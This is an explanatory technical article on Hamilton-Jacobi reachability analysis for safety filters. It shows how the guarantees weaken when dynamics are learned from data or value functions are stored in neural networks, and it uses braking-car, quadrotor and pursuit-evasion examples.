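# How safety guarantees weaken when reachability analysis relies on learned dynamics and neural value functions

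## What reachability analysis proves and what it assumes

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis is a method from control theory for proving that a controller can keep a machine out of dangerous states. An engineer supplies a mathematical description of the machine and of the states that count as failure. The analysis returns the set of starting states from which the machine can stay safe, and a control rule that keeps it safe from there. Both come from the solution to a partial differential equation, which gives the method its name. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists applications including automatic aircraft landing, aerial refuelling and path planning for large groups of vehicles.

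A reachability proof holds for the system that the mathematics describes. Nobody can write down an exact description of a robot that works from camera images, or of a language model, so researchers train neural networks to supply the missing parts. How much of the proof still holds depends on which parts the networks supply and how well researchers can bound the errors.

### From margin to value

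A state is a list of numbers sufficient to predict how a system will behave. For a car driving straight at a wall, the state can be the distance x to the wall and the speed v. The controller chooses an action u at each moment, in this case how hard to brake, up to a maximum deceleration a. The dynamics are the rule f that gives the next state, f(s, u), from the present state s and the action u.

Real systems are also affected by things the controller does not choose, such as wind or worn brakes, and the model itself may contain errors. Reachability analysis combines these into a disturbance d and assumes only that d stays inside a known set. Bansal and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the controller steers away from failure and the disturbance pushes towards it. In this game, the disturbance can depend on the controller's current action. Real wind does not react to the controller,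 but it could happen to be the worst possible wind for the chosen action, and the guarantee has to cover that case.

The designer also specifies the failure set, the states the system must never enter. For two aircraft, it might contain every position in which they are less than five miles apart horizontally, the separation that US regulators require. A margin function l(s) assigns each state a number that is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. The usual choice is the distance to the failure set, so for the car l is x.

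A positive margin does not make a state safe. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) puts the basic problem of the field this way: actions that break no constraint now can still lead to states where disaster is unavoidable. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give the example of a drone that has hit nothing yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The safety value function measures what the margin misses. It is the lowest margin that the system will reach from a given state if the controller does as well as possible:

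V(s) = sup over policies of ( inf over all future times t of l(s_t) )

Here "inf" is the value at the worst moment of a run, and "sup" is the best such value over all policies. If there is a disturbance, the formula also takes the worst case over its possible values.

The car's value function needs no computer. The best policy is to brake fully at once, which stops the car after v²/(2a) metres, so

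V = x − v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s with a = 8 m/s², the stopping distance is 25 m, so the car must start braking at least 25 m from the wall. When the car is 60 m away, the value is 35, the distance that would remain after it stopped. At 20 m away, the margin is still 20 but the value is −5, and a car that brakes fully from there hits the wall at about 9 m/s. Doubling the speed to 40 m/s raises the stopping distance to 100 m. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect for a simulated car on a race track, where the safe region shrinks inwards from the track's edges as speed rises.

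The states with V at or below zero form the backward reachable tube, from which no controller can avoid failure. The remaining states form the safe set. Many computations cover only a finite horizon, so they can miss failures that happen later. Under full braking, the car at 20 m covers 16 m in the first second and has 4 m left, so a one-second analysis would classify it as safe. But it needs 2.5 seconds to stop and would run out of room first. For Wang and colleagues' race car, the value function converged once the horizon reached five seconds.

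From here on, a positive value means safe, and a value of exactly zero counts as unsafe (the car comes to rest against the wall). Papers use different sign conventions, so comparing two of them requires checking the sign first. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) uses a cost that is positive inside the failure set, so its positive values mean failure. Papers that agree on the sign can still differ on zero, which Hsu and colleagues count as safe.

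### The fixed-point equation

The definition of V ranges over every policy and every future moment, and no one can check all of those directly. A much more local condition does the work instead. In discrete time, without a disturbance, it reads

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over actions u of V(f(s, u)) }

The lowest margin from now on is the smaller of the current margin and the lowest margin from the next state onwards. The controller picks the action u that maximizes the next state's value. With a disturbance d, a minimum over d goes inside the maximum over u.

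The braking formula satisfies this equation. If the car brakes at some rate b, no greater than a, for one time step, V falls by (1 − b/a) times the distance the car covers in that step. V therefore falls by one metre for every metre travelled if the car coasts, and doesn't change if it brakes at the full rate a. So the highest value the car can have at the next step equals its value now, and because V never exceeds x, both sides of the equation are equal.

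To solve the equation numerically, one starts with l as a first guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. After k rounds, the result is the lowest margin over the next k steps. The values never increase from one round to the next, and in well-behaved problems they converge.

Starting from l matters, because the equation has more than one solution. A constant below the lowest margin anywhere also satisfies it, and labels every state unsafe. The true value function is the largest of the solutions. Wang and colleagues note that for a related reason ordinary reinforcement-learning updates may fail to find it: the equation is not a contraction, meaning that applying it does not pull two different guesses together. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

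V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over u of V(f(s, u)) }

This version has a single solution, which approaches the true value function as γ approaches 1. When γ is less than 1, the extra weight on the present margin can only raise the solution, so a state from which failure is unavoidable may be classified as safe. Wang and colleagues set γ to 0.9995 for their race car.

In continuous time the fixed-point equation becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi equation of the method's name:

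min{ ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V · f(s, u), l(s) − V } = 0

In this form, f gives the state's rate of change, and V equals l at the end of the horizon. The gradient ∇V points in the direction that increases V fastest, and the best safety action moves the state furthest in that direction. Neural methods generally train on one of these two equations.

### A filter that intervenes only at the edge

The value function defines a fallback policy, which always takes the action that leads to the highest next value. This policy is useless for driving on its own, because the car would brake immediately when 60 m from the wall and stay stopped 35 m away. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) explains that, in general, the optimal safe control never lets the system move closer to the boundary of the safe set, so the common practice is to switch to it only when the value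 is close to zero.

In a least-restrictive safety filter, a nominal policy proposes an action. This policy is designed for the task and may not account for safety, so the filter computes the value of the state the action would lead to. If that value is positive, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the fallback policy's action.

When V is exact, this keeps the system safe forever, and the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose V(s) is positive now.

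1. By the fixed-point equation, V(s) is the smaller of l(s) and the best available next value, so both of those are positive too.
2. Since l(s) is positive, the system is not in the failure set.
3. If the filter accepts the nominal action, the next value is positive, because that is what the filter checked. If it rejects the action, the fallback policy reaches the best available next value, which step 1 showed to be positive.
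4. Either way the next state also has positive value, and the argument starts again from there.

Hsu and colleagues prove a more general theorem that covers bounded disturbances and several other kinds of filter, with this result as a corollary. The proof does not depend on the nominal policy, so the guarantee holds even if that policy is a badly trained network or an adversary. V also does not have to be the largest solution of the fixed-point equation. Any smaller solution gives an equally safe but more restrictive filter, which allows deliberately cautious approximations. The guarantee does not extend to approximations that don't satisfy the equation.

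The filter needs to check the value at the next state because the controller acts only at discrete times. Suppose the car approaches the wall at 20 m/s, its controller acts every tenth of a second, and its nominal policy never brakes. At 26 m from the wall, the value is 1. Coasting for one more step would bring the car to 24 m and a value of −1, so the filter brakes at 26 m and the car stops a metre short of the wall. A filter that checked only the present state would let the car coast at 26 m, where the value is still positive, and brake at 24 m, so the car would hit the wall at 4 m/s. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of delay in a simulated rocket that had to reach a landing pad within one second. The theory guaranteed arrival, but the rocket ended slightly outside the pad because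 the simulation moved in discrete steps and the filter switched slightly late.

### The assumptions behind the proof

The proof assumes that the dynamics and failure set are correct, the value function is exact, the state is observed, and the deployed system is the one the engineer modelled. As the car example shows, a least-restrictive filter leaves little room for error in these assumptions because it acts only once the safety margin is used up.

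The proof depends first on the dynamics model. If the brakes deliver 6 m/s² but the model has 8, the car needs 33 m to stop, and a filter that waits until 25 m lets it hit the wall at 10 m/s. The engineer could have included that uncertainty in the disturbance. With a bound that allows for a loss of 2 m/s², the filter brakes at 33 m and the proof holds again, but the car then brakes earlier than necessary on every good road. Hsu and colleagues point out that one can always make the disturbance set large enough to explain any recorded history, but such a set also allows any future behavior, so no state is safe. The difficulty is finding a bound that is true and still small enough for the machine to do useful work.

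The dynamics also include the limits on the controls. With unlimited braking, every positive distance would be safe. Wang and colleagues tested a hand-built certificate that accounted only for the track's edges and ignored the limits on their race car's acceleration. The same kind of filter kept 68 of 100 simulated runs free of collisions with this certificate, and all 100 with the value function they had computed on a fine grid.

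An error in the value function can be similarly dangerous, even when the dynamics model is exact. If the computed V is 2 m too high, the car starts braking 23 m from the wall and hits it at nearly 6 m/s. If V is too low, the error often only restricts the car's movement more than necessary, so most work focuses on bounding how far V can be too high.

The filter evaluates V at the robot's estimated state. If a range sensor reads 3 m too long, the robot crashes at about 7 m/s even when the value function and model are exact. Hsu and colleagues call perfect observation an acceptable simplification in many settings. They treat occlusion and sensor noise separately, using the set of states consistent with the robot's observations so far. The filter must then keep the robot safe whichever of those states it is in.

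No calculation can detect an error in the failure set. If a cyclist is standing a metre in front of a wall and the designer entered only the wall, the filter will keep the vehicle from hitting the wall, as proved, but may let it hit the cyclist. The failure set is easy to define for a wall or a minimum separation between aircraft, but much harder to define for a spill or a harmful sentence. Wang and colleagues add that in changing environments designers often cannot specify the constraints fully in advance.

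The guarantee also depends on the conditions in which the system is deployed, since a model that is accurate for the car the engineer measured can be wrong when the same car tows a trailer. Engineers of self-driving cars call the stated range of conditions in which a system must work its operational design domain. Hsu and colleagues use this idea to answer the common complaint that such guarantees promise absolute safety, which is impossible. In their view, a guarantee is only a statement of the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a particular class of failure.

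Under those conditions, the exact guarantee covers every disturbance in the set for all time, with no probability involved. A probabilistic guarantee allows some failures even when every assumption holds. Hsu and colleagues find that acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but worrying for a car on a public road, where the dangerous events are often the rare ones that a statistical assessment misses.

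### Why exact solutions stop at about five dimensions

Few systems have a value function as simple as the braking formula. The standard method lays a grid over the state space and solves the equation at every grid point. The solution is approximate, but its error shrinks towards zero as the grid gets finer. Wang and colleagues treat the grid solution for their race car as the ground truth for judging other methods.

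The memory and computing time required grow exponentially with the number of state variables. That race car has five state variables, two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. Its grid has 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, or about 159 million, which take up about 640 megabytes at four bytes each. Adding a sixth variable with 50 grid values would increase that to 32 gigabytes, and a seventh with as many values would increase it to 1.6 terabytes. Finer grids also require smaller time steps, so computing time grows even faster than memory.

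*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) calls grid methods practically intractable beyond five dimensions, while Wang et al., Hsu et al. and Ganai et al. put the limit at six. When a system's structure allows it, engineers can sometimes go further by splitting the system into parts and solving each separately. Three cars that must avoid one another, each with a position and a heading, already have nine state variables, and a camera image has thousands.

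A neural network avoids the grid by storing the value function in its weights. The computation needed for training then depends on how complicated the function is, not on the number of grid points. However, a grid's error shrinks in a known way as the grid gets finer, while a trained network may be wrong by an unknown amount at any state, including states just outside the tube, where the filter has no margin left.

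## A quadrotor with learned dynamics: replacing an exact model with an error bound

The braking proof fails if the brakes are even slightly weaker than the model assumes. At 7.2 m/s² instead of 8, the car needs 27.8 m to stop, so if the filter waits until the car is 25 m from the wall to brake, the car hits the wall at about 6.3 m/s. The computation does not reveal the problem, because the value function is an exact solution for a car with the assumed brakes.

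A disturbance bound that covers the loss would restore the proof, but usually nobody knows one in advance. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) estimated one from flight data while a quadrotor, a small four-rotor helicopter, learned to fly up and down in a room.

### From flight data to an error bound

The quadrotor's state s consists of its altitude and its vertical speed. It fails if it touches the floor at 0 m or the ceiling at 2.8 m. The model of its vertical acceleration is

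acceleration = k u + g + k₀ + d(s)

Here u is the thrust command, between 0 and 1, and g is gravity, −9.8 m/s². The team found the constants k and k₀ by running the motors with the vehicle on a scale. The term d, an unknown function of the state, represents all the forces that the model leaves out. The method turns flight data into a bound on d in four steps.

1. The computer records the state and the thrust command, and estimates the acceleration from successive measurements.
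2. It subtracts the acceleration that the model predicts without d. The remainder is a noisy measurement of d at that state.
3. It fits a Gaussian process to these remainders, which gives a mean and a standard deviation for d at every state, including states the vehicle has never visited.
4. At each point of a grid, it takes the interval within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. This interval, D(s), holds 95% of the probability.

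A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before seeing any data, its user chooses a kernel k(s, s′), which sets how closely the function's values at two states are related. Fisac and colleagues used a kernel that falls off smoothly with distance, and fitted its scale and reach to the data. The simplest case has one measurement y at a state s₁, a prior mean of zero, a prior variance σ² and a noise variance τ²:

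mean(s) = k(s, s₁) y / (σ² + τ²)

variance(s) = σ² − k(s, s₁)² / (σ² + τ²)

Suppose σ is 1 m/s², τ is 0.1 m/s² and the measured error is 0.5 m/s². At s₁ the bound runs from 0.30 to 0.69 m/s². At a state where the kernel has fallen to 0.6, it runs from −1.28 to 1.87. Far from s₁ it runs from −1.96 to 1.96, a range that comes entirely from the prior.

### The error as an adversary

Reachability analysis lets d take the worst value in D(s) at every state. The best rate at which the controller can be sure of raising the safety value is then

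max over u of min over d in D(s) of ∇V · f(s, u, d)

and this expression replaces the corresponding term in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Near the floor, the worst error is the one that pushes the vehicle down hardest. If the interval misses the true d, the computed safe set may contain unsafe states.

The fallback policy can keep the system safe even if the bound is wrong in some states. In the car example, consider all the states with a value of 5, from which the car would stop 5 m short of the wall. The value cannot fall below 5 without passing through one of these states. If the true error lies inside the bound at all of them, the fallback policy can hold the value at 5, however wrong the bound is elsewhere. Fisac and colleagues prove this for every non-negative level of V. The result only helps if the fallback policy takes over at a level where the bound is right. An ordinary least-restrictive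 filter switches to the fallback policy only when the value reaches zero, where the bound may be wrong.

### Checking the bound in flight

Computing a new safe set took the quadrotor's computer about two seconds, and larger systems can need minutes. Between computations, the controller runs a faster test. It updates the Gaussian process with the latest measurements and calculates λ(s), the probability that the true error at the current state lies inside the interval used for the current value function. Just after a new computation, λ is 0.95 everywhere. If the measured errors drift towards the edge of the interval, λ falls, and once it drops below a chosen threshold, the fallback policy takes over even if the value is still positive. The fallback policy keeps the value from falling at that moment with probability at least λ(s).

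That statement applies only to one state at one moment. Fisac and colleagues also define a stronger test, based on the probability that the bound holds everywhere on some level set of the value function between zero and its current value. If the fallback policy took control whenever that probability fell to a threshold, the vehicle would stay safe for all time with at least the threshold probability. But the numerical methods available to them could evaluate the bound jointly at only about 25 points, too few for a useful estimate, so they used the local test in flight.

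In the first of three experiments, the learning controller started with all its weights at zero, so the vehicle began in free fall. The team fixed the bound at ±1.5 m/s² instead of learning it, and switched off the online test. At the edge of the safe set, the fallback policy commanded full thrust, and the quadrotor levelled off just above the floor. By 60 seconds, the learning controller was roughly following a path that alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m.

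The second experiment started from the same fixed bound and replaced it with a learned one after 10 seconds of data. This bound was too narrow, so the new safe set was too large. The measured errors soon approached the bound, and the online test repeatedly intervened to keep the vehicle away from the ground. A bound learned from 20 seconds of data gave a safe set of intermediate size, and the test did not intervene again.

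In the third experiment, the team switched on a fan that disturbed the vehicle most strongly near the floor. The quadrotor hit the ground several times without the online test, but with the test it stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight. This is the best evidence for the test, but the theory does not cover it because the proofs take d to be a fixed function of the state, and the fan changed that function mid-flight. The fan's effect also grew as the vehicle descended, so the mismatch appeared while the vehicle was still high enough to respond, whereas a sudden change close to the floor would give no such warning.

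### What the 95% refers to

If d is a draw from the Gaussian process prior, the interval contains the true error at any one state with probability 0.95, given the data used to compute it. If the interval contains the error at every state on a level set of V, the fallback policy can keep the system above that level forever. This doesn't mean that 95% of flights are safe, because the interval must hold at many states at once. If the errors at ten states were independent, all ten intervals would hold with probability only 0.60.

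A bound that holds everywhere at once has to be much wider than one that holds at a single point. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calculates such a bound for a simulated system with two state variables. To cover all 15,129 combinations of state and action on the grid at once with 90% probability, the bound had to extend 4.73 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 2.15 for a single combination.

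The probability also depends on the prior. In a second simulation, Oh and colleagues computed safe sets from the same 50 observations with different kernels. One kernel recovered 92.4% of the true safe set, and another, which allows rougher functions, recovered 57.0%. Both sets were safe, although the true dynamics did not come from either prior. With the rougher kernel, the largest error was 4.30 standard deviations, within the allowance of 4.44.

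Engineers can instead use a bound that holds for a fixed unknown function, without treating the function as a random draw. The survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) recommends such non-Bayesian bounds where robust safety guarantees are required. These bounds require a limit on the function's norm, a measure of its complexity relative to the kernel. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive this limit from what they know about a machine. They found that implementations of automatic controller tuning typically set the bound's width to a constant, such as two standard deviations, which voids the guarantee. In their simulations, the bound was significantly violated even in fairly benign cases.

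### How a small error grows

Even if the error bound is correct, and the model's rate of change is never wrong by more than ε, the predicted state can still end up far from the true one. How far depends on the Lipschitz constant L of the model f. For the same action, the rates of change that f predicts at two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states.

Start the real system and the model in the same state and apply the same sequence of actions to both. Let e(t) be the distance between them at time t. It grows for two reasons. The model is wrong by up to ε at the real state, and it is also being evaluated at a slightly different state, which adds up to L e(t). So

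de/dt ≤ ε + L e

Multiplying by exp(−Lt) and integrating from e(0) = 0 gives

e(T) ≤ ε (exp(LT) − 1) / L

With L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.017 at T = 1 and 1.47 at T = 5, so a horizon five times as long makes it 86 times as large. The bound cannot be tightened in general, because some systems reach it exactly. For example, this happens when the model is ds/dt = s and the true dynamics are ds/dt = s + 0.01.

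This calculation fixes the actions in advance. In the reachability game, the controller chooses each action after observing the present state, so it can correct the effects of earlier errors before they grow. Give the same unstable system a control:

ds/dt = s + u + d, with |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.01

and let failure be |s| ≥ 2. Without the error, the controller can keep the system safe from any state with |s| ≤ 1, where its strongest action at least balances the drift. With the worst possible error, it can do so from |s| ≤ 0.99. The error costs 0.01 of the safe set on each side, however long the horizon, while the open-loop bound grows without limit.

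Feedback helps here because the controller can counteract the error. The braking car cannot do this because it is already braking as hard as it can, so losing 0.8 m/s² of deceleration lengthens its stopping distance by the full 2.8 m. The open-loop formula is therefore a poor guide to how much a model error shrinks a safe set, and an engineer has to solve the game with the error included.

### Safe sets built from trajectories

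Fisac and colleagues started from an approximate model and learned only its error. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (Choi, Strong and colleagues, 2025) uses no model. The dynamics enter the Hamilton-Jacobi equation through a single term, the Hamiltonian, which is the highest rate at which the controller can raise V from a given state. The method computes a lower bound on this rate from recorded data.

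Each data point i contains a state s_i, an action u_i and the state's measured rate of change v_i. At a new state s, the same action would produce a rate of change within L|s − s_i| of v_i, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the unknown dynamics. It therefore raises V at a rate of at least

∇V · v_i − L |s − s_i| |∇V|

The method takes the highest such figure over all data points. For example, a recorded action might raise the value at a rate of 0.5. If L is 2 and the gradient has length 1, the same action is guaranteed to raise the value at a rate of at least 0.1 from a state 0.2 away. At a distance of 0.3, the guaranteed rate is −0.1, so this data point no longer shows that the controller can hold the value steady. Since the result never exceeds the true Hamiltonian, the computed value never exceeds the true value, and the computed safe set lies inside the true one. This guarantee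 is deterministic, but it requires a valid L.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated XV-15, an aircraft whose rotors tilt forwards as it changes from hovering to cruising. They started with a small set of states from which an existing controller could recover, flew 50 one-second trajectories inside it, and used the data to compute a larger safe set. Each later round added 20 trajectories. After 20 rounds, the computed set covered 51.6% of the true safe set's volume, and every flight had stayed safe. Instead of a single L, they used a table of sensitivities, one for each pair of state variables, and estimated its entries from flight data, so the proof for the XV-15 depends on those estimates.

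The method also assumes exact measurements. Bajelani, Strong and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Direct Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Safe Set Computation under Measurement Noise*, add terms for sensor noise, disturbances and the error in estimating velocities from successive positions. More data shrinks the term for the distance to the nearest recorded state and, under favorable conditions, removes the extra caution that disturbances cause, but the noise terms remain. If the state readings can be off by σ and the state changes no faster than M, the velocity estimate can be off by about 2√(LMσ) even at the best sampling interval. With L and M both equal to 1, a reading error of 0.01 can cause a velocity error of about 0.2. The engineer has to supply σ, M, L and the size of the disturbance.

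### Why finite data cannot supply a worst-case bound

Suppose an engineer tests the car's brakes every 10 m along a road and measures exactly 8 m/s² each time. These measurements could miss a strip of gravel between two test points where the brakes deliver only 5 m/s². Similarly, for any dynamics that fit a finite data set, there are others that fit equally well but differ by any chosen amount somewhere between the recorded states. The worst case over all dynamics consistent with the data is therefore unbounded.

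A Lipschitz constant rules out the gravel. If the deceleration can change by at most 0.1 m/s² per metre of road, it cannot fall below 7.5 m/s² anywhere between the tests, and a car that starts braking 26.7 m from the wall will stop in time. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) makes the same kind of assumption and justifies it on the grounds that many methods estimate the constant from data. But the steepest change in the data is only a lower bound on the constant. On this road the steepest recorded change is zero, so the naive estimate of the constant is also zero, which would mean that the brakes work equally well everywhere.

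Even with a known constant, greater precision requires much more data. Halving the distance between data points in n dimensions takes about 2ⁿ times as many points. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, studied how many independently sampled runs it takes to map the states a system can occupy after time T, to within a distance r. In the worst case, the number grows as (exp(LT)/r)ⁿ for any estimator. With L = 1 and two state variables, increasing T from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of runs by about 3,000.

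Researchers disagree about which assumption to add to the data. Fiedler and colleagues replace the Gaussian-process bound with a known Lipschitz constant, which they think engineers can often derive from physics or detailed simulations. Oh and colleagues replace the Lipschitz constant with a Gaussian-process bound, because they find the constant hard to certify from finite data. Each group has a good argument against the assumption it drops. Liu, Cho and Choi (2026), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty*, avoid the Lipschitz constant by assuming that the form of the equations is known and only their coefficients are uncertain, with a Gaussian prior. Physics often justifies assuming a known form for rigid machines, and data from one region then also limits the error in distant ones. The filter still has to allow for uncertainty in the coefficients. When they treated the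 average estimate of the coefficients as exact, the computed safe set included states from which failure was unavoidable.

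## Neural value functions when the dynamics are known: proving a bound on the network's error

Even when the dynamics are known exactly, a neural network that stores the value function will be wrong somewhere. The filter therefore needs a bound on how far the network's value can exceed the true value.

### Training on the equation

Networks usually learn from examples with known answers. Nobody has the answers for a nine-dimensional system, so Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, trained their network on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation itself. The network takes a state s and a time t, and outputs V(s, t), the lowest margin between t and the end of the horizon T. A computer can differentiate the network at any point and evaluate the left-hand side of the equation there:

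residual = min{ ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V · f(s, u), l(s) − V }

The true value function has a residual of zero wherever it is differentiable, so training samples random states and times and adjusts the weights to shrink the residual. A second penalty applies at time T, where V must equal l. Without it, the network could converge to a constant below every margin, which also has zero residual.

The network first learns to match l at the end of the horizon, time T. The sampled times then move gradually backwards, so that each new stretch builds on values already learned. Bansal and Tomlin also replaced the usual ReLU units with sine functions. The residual and the fallback policy both depend on the network's gradient, and a ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its gradient jumps where they meet.

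The main test was Air3D, a standard problem in which a pursuer tries to get within 0.25 m of an evader moving at the same speed. Its three state variables are the relative position and heading, and an almost exact solution is available for comparison. After 16 hours of training on one GPU, the learned backward reachable tube had a volume error of 0.43%. Training time grew slowly with dimension, from 16 hours for these three state variables to 17 for six, 20 for nine and 25 for ten. The nine-variable problem had one pursuer and two evaders. From some positions the pursuer could force the evaders to collide with each other, a danger that analyzing each pair of vehicles separately misses.

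Bansal and Tomlin acknowledged that the network will inevitably make errors, which makes a theoretical guarantee difficult.

### Why a small average residual is not enough

A function can satisfy the equation almost everywhere and still be badly wrong. Imagine a car with no brakes rolling at 1 m/s towards a wall that spans the whole road. It can slide sideways at up to 1 m/s, which doesn't help. Let D be the distance to the wall (negative beyond it), x the sideways position and τ the time left in the horizon. The margin is D and the true value is D − τ. Compare this with

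W = D − min{ τ, |x| }

At the end of the horizon τ is zero, so W equals the margin, as it should. Near the centre of the road, W rises by one metre for every metre the car slides towards the centre line. This offsets the metre W loses as the car rolls forwards, so the residual is zero. Further out, W is the true value. But on the centre line W equals D, as if the car were standing still. With 2 m to go and 5 seconds left, the true value is −3 and W is 2.

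The equation fails only at the ridge on the centre line, where a car has no further to slide. A smooth network could reproduce W by rounding off this ridge. The residual would reach a magnitude of 1 inside the rounded strip and be zero outside it. If the strip is 2 cm wide and the road 20 m wide, the average magnitude is at most 0.001. Narrowing the strip brings this average arbitrarily close to zero, but the error on the centre line stays at about 5 m.

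In high dimensions, random sampling can also miss a bad region. DeepReach draws about 65,000 points per training step, or 6.5 billion over 100,000 steps. In ten dimensions, a box that spans a tenth of the range of each variable fills one ten-billionth of the volume, so on average less than one of the 6.5 billion points would land in it.

### What the convergence theorem proves

Hofgard (2024), in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, replaces the average with the maximum, so the loss is the largest error in the final condition plus a multiple of the largest residual anywhere. Hofgard proves that if this loss goes to zero over a sequence of networks, their values converge uniformly to the true value function, meaning that the largest error over any bounded region of states also goes to zero. The loss of the false solution W does not go to zero, because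 its largest residual stays at 1 however narrow the strip. Hofgard also proves that networks with arbitrarily small loss exist if the value function is smooth enough.

The convergence theorem describes a limit, but a trained network has a fixed loss above zero. Hofgard gives no bound on the error at that loss and no guarantee that training will reduce the loss further. The proof also assumes that the maximum can be computed to any accuracy, but in practice training takes the maximum over sampled points. The proof further requires a value function that is differentiable everywhere. Many safety problems don't have one, because the best action switches abruptly, for example between turning left and turning right. Even in Air3D, the surface of the backward reachable tube has sharp edges.

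Changing the loss helps in practice. Hofgard took a DeepReach network that had trained on Air3D for about 16 hours and found it was least accurate when the two vehicles faced each other. About five more minutes of training on the largest residual visibly improved the tube there and reduced the maximum error.

### Certifying the largest residual

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, supply the missing bound for a network with nonzero loss. Suppose the network differs from l by at most ε₁ at time T, and its residual is never larger than ε₂. The network is then close to the solution of a slightly altered problem in which the value drifts by up to ε₂ per second. Over the remaining time the drift adds up, so

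|V_network − V| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ (T − t)

For the car without brakes, ε₂ is 1 and the bound at 5 seconds is 5 m, which is the actual error.

If ε denotes the right-hand side, every state where the network's value exceeds ε is safe, and every state where it is −ε or lower is unsafe. The proof does not show whether the states in between are safe, so a filter has to treat them as unsafe.

To establish ε₁ and ε₂, Solanki and colleagues turn the network and its derivatives into formulas and pass them to an SMT solver, a program that either finds numbers satisfying a set of formulas or proves that there are none. The solver searches for a point where the residual exceeds the limit. If it finds one, they train the network further on samples near that point and run the search again. Because the solver works to a numerical tolerance, it may report a false counterexample, but it is always correct when it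 reports that none exists.

This certificate is a proof, but it takes a lot of computation even for a small problem. The demonstration used a double integrator, a point mass whose controller sets its acceleration, with two state variables and a one-second horizon. The network had a single layer of 16 neurons, compared with DeepReach's three layers of 512. Certifying ε = 0.30 took 14 minutes of training and 23 minutes of solving. After two more rounds, the team certified ε = 0.243, a step that took the solver 92 minutes. Training could not get the loss below the next target, 0.2187. The whole process took about three hours and still left a large error, because by the team's formula the function defining the initial set runs only from −0.5 at the centre to 0 at the edge.

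### Training errors towards the cautious side

The CARe bound raises the safety threshold everywhere by an amount that depends on the worst residual anywhere. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, try to prevent the dangerous errors during training instead. Their starting point is that a safety filter doesn't need the equation to hold exactly. It is enough that V equals l at the end of the horizon and that two inequalities hold everywhere:

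V ≤ l

∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V · f(s, u) ≥ 0

The second condition is that some action always keeps the value from falling. A function that meets these conditions is called a subsolution, and it never exceeds the true value function. DeepReach penalizes positive and negative residuals equally, so its errors are as likely to make the value too high as too low.

ConDR builds the first inequality into the network by setting V to l minus τ times a quantity that is always positive. This also makes V equal to l when τ is zero. For the second inequality, ConDR uses a one-sided penalty that applies whenever the left-hand side falls below a small margin ε. Aiming for ε instead of zero allows the inequality to hold despite small training errors. On its own, this penalty led the network to classify every state as unsafe, so ConDR adds a term that rewards keeping one of the two inequalities tight.

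Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of the shifted problem lies below the true value, by no more than ετ. Their proof doesn't cover the trained network, which training only encourages to satisfy the second inequality. In tests on four systems, with 3, 6, 9 and 13 state variables, the trained networks violated the inequalities at 1 to 3% of randomly sampled points, compared with 25 to 52% for DeepReach. Training took from 15,000 epochs for the smaller systems to 104,000 for a 13-variable quadrotor, but the paper doesn't give running times.

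On the six-variable version of Air3D, ConDR's value was at or below the true value at 99.4% of states, compared with 46.6% for DeepReach. The improvement in actual runs was smaller. The team started 400 runs per trained network from states known to be safe, against a pursuer that used a learned worst-case strategy. Without a filter, 16% of runs ended in a collision, compared with 9.8% with DeepReach and 7.8% with ConDR. An exact value function would have prevented nearly all of these collisions, so an error rate below 1% of states is a poor guide to how often the filter fails when an adversary is steering the system. On the three-variable version, 0.4% of runs with ConDR ended in a collision, compared with 4.0% with DeepReach.

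On the quadrotor, the collision rate fell from 8.5% without a filter to 8.1% with DeepReach and 5.2% with ConDR. Nobody could check whether the starting states were safe, so some of the collisions may have been unavoidable.

The margin ε also protects against errors in the dynamics. If the inequality holds with ε to spare, it still holds when the model's value for the best achievable rate of change of V is off by up to ε. In tests with a faster pursuer and a slower evader than in the filter's model, the collision rate stayed roughly level until the relative change in speed reached about ε. A filter trained with a margin of zero deteriorated almost as quickly as DeepReach did.

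### Proving only what the filter needs

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, relax the requirements further. They fix a fallback policy in advance and prove two statements about the network:

1. Every state with a safe value is outside the failure set.
2. From every state with a safe value, the fallback policy leads to another state with a safe value.

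Together these keep the system safe forever, by the same step-by-step argument as for the exact value function. The values can be wrong as long as the boundary of the safe set is valid. But the set contains only states from which this policy stays safe, and the best controller might keep the system safe from more states.

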